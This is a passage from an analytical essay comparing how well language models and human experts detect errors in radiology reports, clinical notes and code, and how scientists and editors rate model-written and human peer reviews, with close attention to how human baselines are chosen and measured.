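Developers can also pool models. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, all the systems together caught many more of the planted errors than the best one alone. Comparing three people with one run of a model is therefore uneven too, unless the aim is to compare what each achieves for its price.

### Expertise that matches the work

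In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two older models with a much wider range of people. They used errors that radiologists at one hospital had made in ordinary work and later corrected. Eight people read 200 reports, of which 100 had no errors and the other 100 had 120 errors in total.

| Reader | Errors found | False-positive rate |
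|---|---|---|
| Two non-physicians | 38% | 17% |
| Two non-radiologists | 66% | 13% |
| Two junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Two senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |

DeepSeek-R1 found more than twice as many errors as the non-physicians, with a much lower false-positive rate, but none of the overall differences between the model and the radiologists was statistically significant. Testing only the non-physicians could have led to the claim that the model far exceeds humans, and readers who did not check who the humans were would have been misled about radiologists.

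The senior radiologists did no better than the juniors here, perhaps because of which errors Zhou and colleagues kept. They used 1,363 of 4,480 corrected reports, leaving out corrected misdiagnoses, disputed cases, and reports whose errors nobody could verify without looking at the images again. This made it easier to agree on the right answers, but it also removed cases in which a senior radiologist's experience should help most. The remaining errors were visible in the text, which was the only input the models had.

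The mix of errors also affects the ranking. Junior radiologists found 84% of the 19 superfluous additions, and DeepSeek-R1 found 53%. Of the 27 errors in meaning, DeepSeek-R1 found 93% and the senior radiologists found 74%. These percentages are rough because the counts are small, but a collection with more additions would have favoured the juniors.

DeepSeek-R1 may also have had a small advantage from the answer key. The researchers used models including DeepSeek-R1 to flag possible errors while compiling the key, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions. If DeepSeek-R1 flagged an error and the radiologist accepted it, the model could probably find that error again.

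*Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 analysis of cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports* compared GPT-4 with three residents at diagnosing inflammation of the heart muscle from written reports, a task where specialist knowledge counted for more. The residents' accuracies were 86%, 89% and 91%. GPT-4 was comparable to the resident who scored 86% and significantly worse than the other two. If the researchers had recruited only the first resident, they would have reported that GPT-4 was comparable to the human baseline.

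A job title can be too broad a measure of expertise. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study were experienced in Python but did not always know the library that a program used. To measure what specialists can do, a researcher would have to match people to individual programs, for example by giving a program that uses an encryption library to someone who works with that library.

### Two doctors and a set of clinical notes

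Doctors' notes are a harder test than radiology proofreading because the reader often needs medical knowledge to notice an error. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) built *MEDEC*, a collection of texts that each contain either one error or none. One note describes a young man who collapses while pitching in a baseball game and gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The correct diagnosis is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

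The test set has 925 texts. In 597 of them, the scenario comes from a medical exam question, and annotators wrote a right or wrong answer into the text. The other 328 are real notes from hospitals in Washington state, and medical students planted errors in some of them. Models and two doctors had to decide whether each text contained an error, identify the sentence and correct it. The table shows how often they were right about whether there was an error:

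| | All texts | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 72.9% | 57.6% |

Ben Abacha and colleagues conclude that doctors still outperform the models, which is a reasonable summary of the first column. On the exam-based texts, however, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview beat one doctor and lost to the other. It did much worse on the hospital notes. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen material like the exam-based texts in training, whereas the hospital notes were private.

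The weaker doctor, Doctor 2, led the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by only 1.4 points overall, which is also too small a lead to mean much. The doctors worked on 569 of the 925 texts, while the models did all of them. The published percentages fit 255 texts for Doctor 1 and 310 for Doctor 2. Those nearly add up to 569, so the doctors probably read mostly different texts. With samples of that size, each doctor's overall score has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

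The ranking reverses if the measure is catch rate instead of accuracy. For every type of error, o1-preview flagged a larger share of the faulty texts than either doctor did. Its published rates add up to 452 of the 475 faulty texts, or 95%. But its overall accuracy then implies that it also flagged 278 of the 450 correct texts, or 62%. The doctors flagged far fewer of the correct texts.

Later accounts can change the baseline unnoticed. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) gives MEDEC's best scores for correcting errors as 0.774 for a doctor and 0.704 for a model. The score averages three automatic measures of similarity to the reference correction. But the doctor's figure comes from the hospital notes and the model's from the exam-based texts. Over both kinds of text, the same doctor scored 0.712 and the same model 0.698, so the gap shrinks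 from 0.070 to 0.014. On the exam-based texts alone, the model outscored the doctor, 0.704 to 0.678.

Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model without human readers, but still made a claim about people. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, they planted 1,024 errors in copies of radiology reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% and Llama 3.3 70B detected 54.0%. GPT-4.1 did worst on physical impossibilities such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, detecting between 34% and 48% of them, depending on the type of scan.

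Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues write that any radiologist would recognise the metal calcifications immediately. This assumes a human baseline of nearly 100%, which nobody measured. The claim may be true of a radiologist who stops to think about the phrase, but a tired reader could easily skim over one odd adjective. The radiologists tested by Gertz and colleagues missed between 5% and 20% of the planted errors.

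### Time, tools and motivation

In the study by Gertz and colleagues, GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest radiologist averaged 25.1. The correction cost per report was $0.03 for GPT-4 and $0.42 for the cheapest radiologist. A hospital with thousands of reports to check might accept a slightly lower catch rate at that lower cost.

DeepSeek-R1 took 17.1 hours to check the 1,263 reports in Zhou and colleagues' main test, or about 49 seconds per report. That is six times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet took and nearly twice as long as the fastest radiologist in the earlier study, though that study used different reports.

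More time should raise the human score, at least until people get tired or bored. Someone who spends 25 seconds on a report would probably find more errors in two minutes. Cowley and colleagues point out that an algorithm, unlike a person, can repeat a task many times without tiring. They advise researchers to remove unnecessary causes of fatigue unless they want to study fatigue.

People get tired in real hospitals. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* states that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals check over 100 reports a day on average, and that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences. Participants in an experiment know they are looking for errors, and half of the reports they see contain one. They are probably more alert than a colleague near the end of a shift, so the experiment may overestimate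 how many errors people catch at work. It may also underestimate how many they could catch with more time and a good reason to use it.

Access to tools can favour either the humans or the model. In the code study, the contractors could run the program but CriticGPT could not, and running a program helps with bugs that are hard to see by reading. Radiologists who get only the text of a report are without the scan, their most useful tool for checking it.

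Researchers often prepare the model more carefully than they prepare the human readers. Zhou and colleagues refined their prompt on 100 reports until the models stopped improving noticeably. The final prompt listed the types of error, included worked examples and told the model to check the report sentence by sentence. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues deliberately used a plain prompt without examples, which may partly explain why their models did worse. A human reader might also benefit from practice, worked examples and a checklist.

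*TasteVal* (2026) compares models with extensively prepared people, though on designing experiments rather than writing critiques. The researchers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid them to study the relevant field for 4–16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. A model that beats this baseline has beaten well-prepared specialists. Using the best attempt slightly favours people, because it picks out lucky attempts, unless the model also gets several attempts.

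Pay could matter a great deal in the code study, where contractors did worse than the models mainly because their reviews were short. A fixed fee per critique gives reviewers a reason to stop after finding one serious bug. Adding a bonus for each confirmed bug would encourage them to keep looking, but it could also lead them to report doubtful bugs, so the researcher would have to deduct pay for false alarms.

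### What a study should report about its human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that AI developers publish about their models. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, but its points about human baselines apply equally to critiques. Many of these points come from K. Wei et al. (2025), whose recommendations deal specifically with human baselines. McCaslin and colleagues criticize developers for claiming scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

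STREAM sets a minimum requirement and a full-credit requirement for each item. For the conditions of the human test, researchers must at least report how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also explain how they motivated people and how long a typical question actually took. These details matter because a poorly motivated or badly equipped group produces an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

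The code study does fairly well on this list:

| What STREAM asks for | What McAleese and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Who the people were and where they came from | Contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT, with a median of five years' Python experience by their own account |
| Human scores and their uncertainty | Preference rates with confidence intervals, and catch rates in a bar chart without printed values |
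| Differences between the human test and the model's | Contractors could run code, consult manuals and decline tasks, while the critic received the request and the answer |
| Time taken | A median of about fifty minutes per critique |

The bar chart is the weakest entry because, under STREAM, scores should appear in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. Self-reported experience is also a poor substitute for a short test, since "five years" could mean occasional scripting or full-time software development, which are very different qualifications for reviewing code.

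McCaslin and colleagues include an invented example of a good description of a human baseline. In it, fifteen experts receive $200 an hour, with bonuses for scores above 60%, 70% and 80%, and 14 later rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Asking contractors in a critique study to rate their effort would help to separate those who searched hard and found nothing from those who stopped early.

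Cowley and colleagues add some advice from experimental psychology. Researchers should run a small pilot to check that participants understand the task, recruit participants from outside the research team, present the items in random order and report how much people differ from one another. They also recommend giving people and models the same items, or at least closely matched ones. This is difficult with MEDEC because the doctors reviewed only part of it.

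Developers do not yet follow such standards consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three reports contained several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three. Even a fully reported baseline can be weak, for example if it relies on two tired volunteers.

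### Which people a claim needs

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that "it is surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models". They defend their choice of baseline by arguing that the contractors were a representative sample of those who produced training data for ChatGPT and CriticGPT.

OpenAI is right to compare a critic model with its present raters, working with their usual tools and pay, if it wants to know whether the model would find bugs that those raters overlook. Excellent programmers who would never take the job are irrelevant to that question. Testing only specialists could even lead OpenAI to reject a critic that would have improved its training data.

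The same result only weakly supports a claim about human ability. McAleese and colleagues also say that CriticGPT outperforms "representative humans", but the contractors came from one company's labelling workforce and were not chosen to represent programmers in general. To find out what people can do, a researcher would need specialists in the relevant library, enough time, payment that rewards a thorough search, and probably more than one reviewer per program. Even that would not establish an upper limit, since a better-organised group might do better.

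Such a study would be expensive, and critics could fairly object that no developer will review ordinary chatbot answers that way. But for high-stakes code, such as software that controls medical equipment, an organisation might well pay for several specialists. In that case, the model is worth adding only if it beats the specialists or finds errors they miss.

Even a developer could usefully compare CriticGPT with more than its contractors' current performance. It could also measure how well the same contractors do when it asks for longer reviews, assigns programs by library or pays for a second reviewer. If one of these changes closed half the gap to CriticGPT, the gain from the critic would be half as large as in the original comparison.

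## How experts rate model and human peer reviews

Before publishing a paper, a journal normally sends it to two or three researchers who work on similar problems. These reviewers write critiques, which an editor uses to decide whether to publish the paper and what its authors must change first. Large machine learning conferences follow much the same procedure, but their reviewers also score each paper numerically.

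Judging a critique of a newly submitted paper takes expertise, because there is no list of known errors to check it against. If a referee complains that a control experiment is missing, only someone who knows the field can say whether the paper needed one. Expert ratings of critiques are therefore slow and expensive to collect, so many studies have instead checked whether a model gives a paper the same score or verdict that people gave it.

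### Why matching the verdict proves little

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice measured how consistent its decisions are. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which organisers randomly split the reviewers into two committees that independently judged about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), which also covers a larger repeat in 2021, reports that the 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021, according to Kim and colleagues.

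A disagreement rate of about a quarter sounds much milder than that. It is lower because it also counts the many papers that both committees rejected:

share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected = disagreement rate ÷ (2 × acceptance rate)

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average and disagreed on about 23%, so each rejected about 51% of the papers the other accepted (23 ÷ 45.4). Two committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have rejected 77% of each other's choices, so the real decisions were far from random. They are still a poor ground truth, because a program that rejected every paper unread would have agreed with a committee about 77% of the time, as often as the other committee did.

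Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had the model DeepSeek-R1 simulate a whole review committee for 50 accepted and 50 rejected submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It predicted 73.7% of the verdicts correctly, compared with the 50% it would have got by always predicting the same verdict. Its scores correlated moderately with the human ones (r = 0.50). The sample left out papers with middling human scores, which probably made the task easier.

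The same system then scored model-written papers alongside human-written papers on the same topics. It scored the model-written paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human-written one higher in 26%. People who judged the papers had no such preference. The program that wrote the papers had predicted its experimental results without running any experiments, so the system was giving good scores to papers with invented results. Li and colleagues attribute the bias partly to a preference for the way language models write. They also found that the system kept marking down human-written papers that discussed topics such as risk and fairness. Comparing scores on ordinary papers would not have revealed either problem.

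Newer models' scores also broadly agree with decisions to accept or reject papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, which is a greater honour. All three models scored the accepted papers higher than the rejected ones, but none scored the talks significantly higher than the posters. Human reviewers did, with median scores of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

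The human scores had an advantage in this test because the conference had used them to make its decisions. Averaging scores from several reviewers also allowed finer distinctions than the single score each model gave. A model could therefore rank papers as well as one typical referee and still fail to distinguish papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters.

"Human" review scores from recent conferences may partly reflect AI use, so a model whose scores match them may partly be matching the output of other models. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) analysed all 7,404 submissions to ICLR 2024 and found that reviewers were already using AI widely. Receiving an AI-assisted review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points on average, and by 4.9 for borderline papers.

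Whether a paper was accepted is also a poor guide to how good its reviews were. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a language model graded human and model-written reviews on qualities such as coverage, evidence and constructiveness. Average grades for reviews of accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by at most 0.37 points on every quality, for every source of reviews. Grades from a model are weak evidence, but the result is plausible because a referee can easily reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

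### GPT-4's comments on papers in 2023

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a pilot by Robertson (2023) in which ten people rated how helpful reviews were. GPT-4 and the human reviewers got the same average score, but the scores for GPT-4's reviews varied more.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, and compared its comments with the published reviews. GPT-4 could read only the first 6,500 tokens (words or fragments of words) of each paper, about half the length of an average paper from the journals, and could not see the figures.

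The researchers measured overlap as the share of one critic's comments that another critic also made. GPT-4 matched the comments, and its matches agreed fairly well with human judgements (F1 of 82.4%). When comparing two human reviewers, the researchers used only as many of the first reviewer's comments as GPT-4 had made on that paper, so that a long human review would not distort the result.

On the journal papers, 30.9% of GPT-4's comments matched those of a given referee, while 28.6% of one referee's comments matched another's. On the ICLR papers, the figures were 39.2% and 35.3%. Liang and colleagues then compared GPT-4's comments with reviews of a different paper from the same journal and broad field. The overlap fell to 0.4%, or 3.9% in a similar test on the ICLR papers, so GPT-4 was not just writing comments that would fit any paper.

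Overlap was higher on rejected ICLR papers, at 47.1% between GPT-4 and a human reviewer, and 43.8% between two human reviewers. (The paper's abstract gives 43.8% as GPT-4's figure, but the results section gives it as the figure for two human reviewers.) Weak papers probably have more obvious flaws, which any critic would mention.

These results are decent evidence that GPT-4 raised the same kinds of concerns as referees. They don't show whether the concerns were justified, because two critics can misread a paper in the same way. Measuring overlap also gives no credit for a real flaw that only one critic found.

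Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers to judge GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. Over half (57.4%) found it helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found it more beneficial than the feedback of at least some human reviewers. That second figure is less impressive than it sounds:

| GPT-4's feedback compared with human feedback | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Less helpful | 17.5% |
| Less helpful than many reviewers', but more helpful than some | 41.9% |
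| About as helpful | 20.1% |
| More helpful | 20.4% |

The 82.4% is the sum of the last three rows. About half of those respondents thought GPT-4 was worse than many reviewers, and only 40.5% of all respondents thought it was at least as helpful as human feedback. The respondents had volunteered to try the tool and knew that a model had written the comments. For a 2023 model that could not see the papers' figures, 40.5% is still quite a good result.

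### How 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms

Kim and colleagues split the referees' reports and the models' reviews of 82 papers into 2,960 review items, each a single criticism of one aspect of a paper. Forty-five scientists, just over half of them faculty members, spent 469 hours rating each item separately.

The critic models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They worked as agents that could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the literature.

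For each item, the scientist answered up to three questions:

1. Correctness: is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any doubt counted as a no, and the rating of that item ended there.
2. Significance: how much does the point matter? A score of 2 meant an insightful point that would help improve the paper, 1 meant a small point worth keeping, such as a typo, and 0 meant a point that would be better removed.
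3. Evidence: does the critique support the point well enough? The scientists answered this only for items that scored 1 or 2 on significance.

An item passes all three tests if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence. After rating the items, the scientist named the best and worst of the paper's human reviewers, of whom there were usually three.

The table gives averages over papers. The significance score covers only correct items, and the evidence column covers only correct items that scored at least 1.

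| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms passed all three tests. Its lead averaged 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3) on the papers that allowed a comparison. Claude and Gemini did not clearly differ from the best human reviewer, and all three models were clearly ahead of the lowest-rated human reviewer.

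### Where GPT-5.2's lead comes from

Readers can use the published counts to follow the items through the three tests. These percentages pool all the items, so they differ slightly from the averages across papers.

| | Correct | Of those, scored 2 for significance | Of those, had enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 1,066 of 1,139 (93.6%) | 570 (53.5%) | 544 (95.4%) | 47.8% |
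| GPT-5.2 | 384 of 442 (86.9%) | 260 (67.7%) | 259 (99.6%) | 58.6% |

GPT-5.2 scored lower than the human reviewer on correctness and only slightly higher on evidence, so most of its lead comes from significance. If its correct points had scored a 2 for significance only as often as the human reviewer's did, its overall share would have been 0.869 × 0.535 × 0.996, or about 46%, slightly below the human share.

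Significance is also the question on which two scientists rating the same item agreed least, at 59.9%. Random disagreement alone wouldn't create a lead, since it affects both sides and mostly averages out over hundreds of items. A shared preference among the scientists for long, well-organised criticisms over the same concern in one sentence would be more serious. It would have favoured the models throughout, because they had to back each claim with quotations and write five to seven sentences of comment on it.

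The agreement on correctness is less reassuring than the 85.8% suggests. Most items were correct, so two people who said "correct" most of the time would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was only 0.28 for correctness, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, because kappa is known to look low when nearly all answers are the same. AC1 for the same ratings was 0.82, which counts as almost perfect agreement. The scientists agreed that most criticisms were correct but agreed much less about which ones were wrong.

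The experts agreed more about the models' mistakes (kappa of 0.47) than about the referees' (0.12), possibly because referees often write things that are hard to call false. In one example that Kim and colleagues print, a referee asks whether the authors would advise using certain other methods of calculation with their own. Even if such a question is pointless, it can hardly be incorrect. The models had to make a definite claim each time, which put them at more risk of error and may explain some of the human reviewers' advantage in correctness.

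### Five criticisms against ten

The best human reviewers wrote 544 items that passed all three tests, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, but the models were limited to five items per paper and the human reviewers were not.

These totals include some items twice. GPT-5.2 reviewed 81 papers, so it could have raised at most 405 items, yet the table lists 442. Two scientists independently rated the items for 27 of the papers, and the study counts both ratings. There were 109 sets of ratings in all, so the average works out as follows:

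| Average per set of ratings | All items | Passed all three | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 10.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The best referee's report would give an author about twice as many good criticisms as GPT-5.2's, but also about three times as many weak ones. The weak criticisms include correct points about typos, which many authors would be glad to have.

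Limiting the models to five criticisms can make it easier for them to reach a high share of good ones, and the headline result is a share. Kim and colleagues call the cap a stricter bar for the models, which is true of the total number of good criticisms, since a model can make at most five. The prompt told the models to raise only significant issues, to put the most important first, and to raise fewer than five if nothing else was worth saying. Nobody told the referees to leave out minor comments. A referee who made five excellent criticisms would score 100%, but adding ten correct notes about typos would lower the score to 33%.

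The researchers also argue that averaging by paper removes the asymmetry. Averaging stops a referee with a very long list from dominating the results, but it doesn't correct for the cap's effect on which points each critic chose to include.

A fairer comparison of shares would use only the five points each referee considers most important. If the best human reviewers picked five of their ten points at random, about 2.4 would pass on average, and they would need three to match GPT-5.2's 60%. Most referees can presumably tell their main objections from minor points such as figure labels, so they might well have matched or beaten GPT-5.2 under the same rule. Nobody has run this test. Scoring only the first five points of each report would be an easy approximation, since referees often start with their main concerns.

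There is also some evidence that the cap did not inflate the models' scores. Kim and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4 on their automatic benchmark, with another model as the judge. When they raised the limit from five items to fifteen, the average review grew from 3.6 items to 7.4, but the share of items that passed all three tests stayed about the same (93.8% and 95.5%). Recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%, so the lower limit had evidently kept some good points out of the reviews.

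This may not hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 71.5% with a limit of five. OpenAIReview, a different tool that uses the same model without a limit, wrote 18.6 items per paper and reached 57.6%. The tools differ in other ways too, so the limit may not be the reason. (The team's own web summary, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, mentions the 95.5% together with an average of 4.7 items, but in the paper that length belongs to the version with Claude Opus 4.7.)

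The scientists also compared whole reviews, which avoids the choice between shares and counts. They judged that GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded the best human reviewer's in 48.6% of cases (confidence interval 38.7% to 58.5%), compared with 32.1% for Claude and 30.3% for Gemini. They thought the best human review was better than GPT-5.2's in the other 51.4%. GPT-5.2 was therefore at most roughly level with the best human reviewer, although its average criticism scored higher.

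The best of three human referees is a hard baseline to beat, and editors can't know in advance which referee that will be. GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the lowest-rated referee in 73.4% of cases. An editor who replaced a randomly chosen referee with GPT-5.2 would probably not get a worse review on average, at least for papers like these. Replacing several referees with models is riskier, partly because the models' reviews repeat one another much more than human reviews do.

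### What the scientists knew, and which papers they read

The scientists could tell which reviews came from models. The researchers labeled the critics "AI Reviewer 1" and so on in the rating sheets, and explained in the guidelines that AI reviews used a fixed structure while human reviews were free-form. Removing the labels would have done little to hide the source unless the researchers had also rewritten the reviews in a common format.

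This could have favoured either side. In the label experiments described earlier, people usually thought less of feedback when they believed a model had written it. If the scientists did the same, the models would have scored higher without the labels. But the scientists had answered an email inviting them to join a project on AI reviewers, so they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues were. The labels did not name the individual models, so they shouldn't have affected the ranking among the three.

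All 82 papers eventually appeared in *Nature* or one of its sister journals, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. The critics read the manuscripts before review, so there was still plenty to criticise, but the sample contains no paper that the journals rejected. The study therefore can't show how well models spot that a paper's central claim is wrong and should not be published, which may be a referee's most valuable service.

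The papers came out between January 2020 and October 2025, and the models wrote their reviews in December 2025. Blocking the publishers' websites stopped the models from looking up the referees' reports, but not from drawing on their training data. A model trained on the final version of a paper might criticise the manuscript for lacking what the authors later added in response to their referees. Testing the models on papers still under review would avoid this.

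### An editor's ratings at the *BMJ*

The *BMJ* has begun comparing model and human reviews of papers under review. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had five models review each submission and compared the results with two human reviews. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. An experienced editor rated every review with the Review Quality Instrument, which has eight questions, each answered on a five-point scale.

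The models scored higher on three of the questions:

| Question | Models | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Useful comments on writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Constructiveness | 4.00 | 3.00 |

These gaps are large, but the preliminary results cover only five submissions, with 25 model reviews and ten human ones. One editor gave all the ratings, so if that editor likes thorough, tidy reviews, the models would do well on every paper. The statistical tests also overstate the evidence because they treat the 25 model reviews as independent, although there are five for each paper.

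An editor can judge whether a review is constructive without checking that its criticisms are true. The scientists in the *Nature* study found the models less accurate than the best referees, and an editor filling in a form like this could easily miss such a difference. The *BMJ* team plans to extend the study to 200 submissions at four journals, add a second editor and ask the authors for their opinions.

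### AI reviews for a whole conference

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the first conference-wide use of model-written reviews on live submissions. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. They cost less than a dollar per paper, and OpenAI donated the computing.

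The system examined each paper in five stages: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

The test of this design used 783 errors that a language model planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 63.9% of them, and a single prompt caught 42.9%. The full system caught correctness errors most often (76.4%) and significance errors least often (44.8%). Its significance stage had caught 53% of the significance errors, so the system found some errors but left them out of the final review. The test did not measure how many of the same errors human reviewers would catch.

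The organisers also surveyed authors and members of the programme committee, who review the papers and recommend decisions. The respondents rated individual reviews on nine statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They thought the AI reviews did better on six of the nine. These were the five largest advantages:

| What the respondents rated | AI average minus human average |
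|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |

The human reviews did better on three of the nine statements. Respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues (a difference of 0.38), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Although respondents had not compared individual criticisms one by one, their ratings were close to the result of the *Nature* study, in which the models raised more important points and made more mistakes.

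The survey had 5,834 responses, but they came from a small, self-selected group. Authors returned 575 ratings of AI reviews, so at most one paper in forty has such a rating.

The mix of respondents also differed between the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and committee members gave the rest. This imbalance can produce a gap by itself. If every author rated every review 0 and every committee member rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35. Biswas and colleagues also report the preference by role, and it was stronger among authors than among committee members. The imbalance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the combined averages are not a very reliable measure of its size.

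Authors also had a reason to rate the AI reviews more favorably. A human reviewer may have just recommended rejecting their paper, whereas the AI review gave no recommendation. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase received the survey together with the decision, so they may well have thought the AI review was fairer than the two negative human reviews.

Overall, 53.9% of the respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed how they evaluated or interpreted the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Some of them may have already noticed the same problems, and others may have thought the AI's points were correct but too minor to affect the decision.

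## Which problems only people or only models find

An editor who already has three referees gains little from a model that repeats their points, even good ones. To find out how often models do this, Kim and colleagues compared the criticisms that people and models made of the same *Nature* papers.

### When two criticisms count as the same

Each review item has a target, a criticism and some evidence. The target is the part of the paper at issue, such as a figure, an equation or a claim. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says that its colours are hard to tell apart, they share a target but make different criticisms. If both say that the error bars are missing but quote different sentences in support, they make the same criticism with different evidence. Kim and colleagues count two items as a match when they share a target and a criticism, even if their evidence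 differs.

The study had 65,704 pairs of items to compare, too many to label by hand, so GPT-5.4 judged them. The researchers checked its judgments against their own labels for 164 pairs. It correctly identified 61 of the 70 matching pairs (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs (96.8%).

So the judge misses some real matches and reports a false match for about 3.2% of the other pairs. If the real match rate is *m*, the judge will report 0.871*m* + 0.032(1 − *m*). Solving for *m* gives

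real match rate = (reported match rate − 0.032) ÷ 0.840

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction matters most when matches are rare. It lowers the judge's match rate from 6.0% to 3.4% for pairs of items by two different people, but hardly changes the rate for pairs by two different models (20.7% before and 20.9% after).

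The human figure therefore depends heavily on three false matches among 94 hand-labelled pairs. If the judge had made only one such mistake, the corrected rate would be 5.7%, and if it had made five, 0.8%. The rate for models would stay between 19% and 23%. Models clearly repeat one another more than people do, but the exact ratio of six to one is uncertain. None of the hand-labelled pairs consisted of two human-written items, so nobody knows whether the judge is equally reliable on those.

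### How much of a referee's report a model covers

The table shows how many of one person's items other critics also raised.

| Other critics | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| One other person | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One model | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three models together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

A review by one model contains about as many of a referee's criticisms as a second referee's review does. Liang and colleagues found a similar result with GPT-4 in 2023. But the model reviews addressed the same parts of the paper as the referees much more often than they made the same criticisms. Authors who received three model reviews instead of three human ones would read about most of the same figures and methods, but would miss more than half of the referees' criticisms of them.

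The models did better on the referees' best points. One model covered 36.3% of the human items that the scientists judged correct, significant and well supported, and three models together covered 59.2%. No model raised the remaining items, about two in five.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much the models duplicate one another. If each of three models covered 27.1% of the human items independently, together they would cover

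1 − (1 − 0.271)³ ≈ 61%

Two independent models would cover about 47%, almost exactly what the three real models covered together. For the good human items, the same calculation gives 74% for three independent models and 59% for two, and the three real models again match the figure for two. Similarity between the models could explain this, but a referee may also make some points that hardly anyone else would think of, which would lower the combined coverage even if the models worked independently.

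In the other direction, at least one person had also raised 74.0% of the models' items. The remaining 26.0% were new, and they were nearly as good as the rest:

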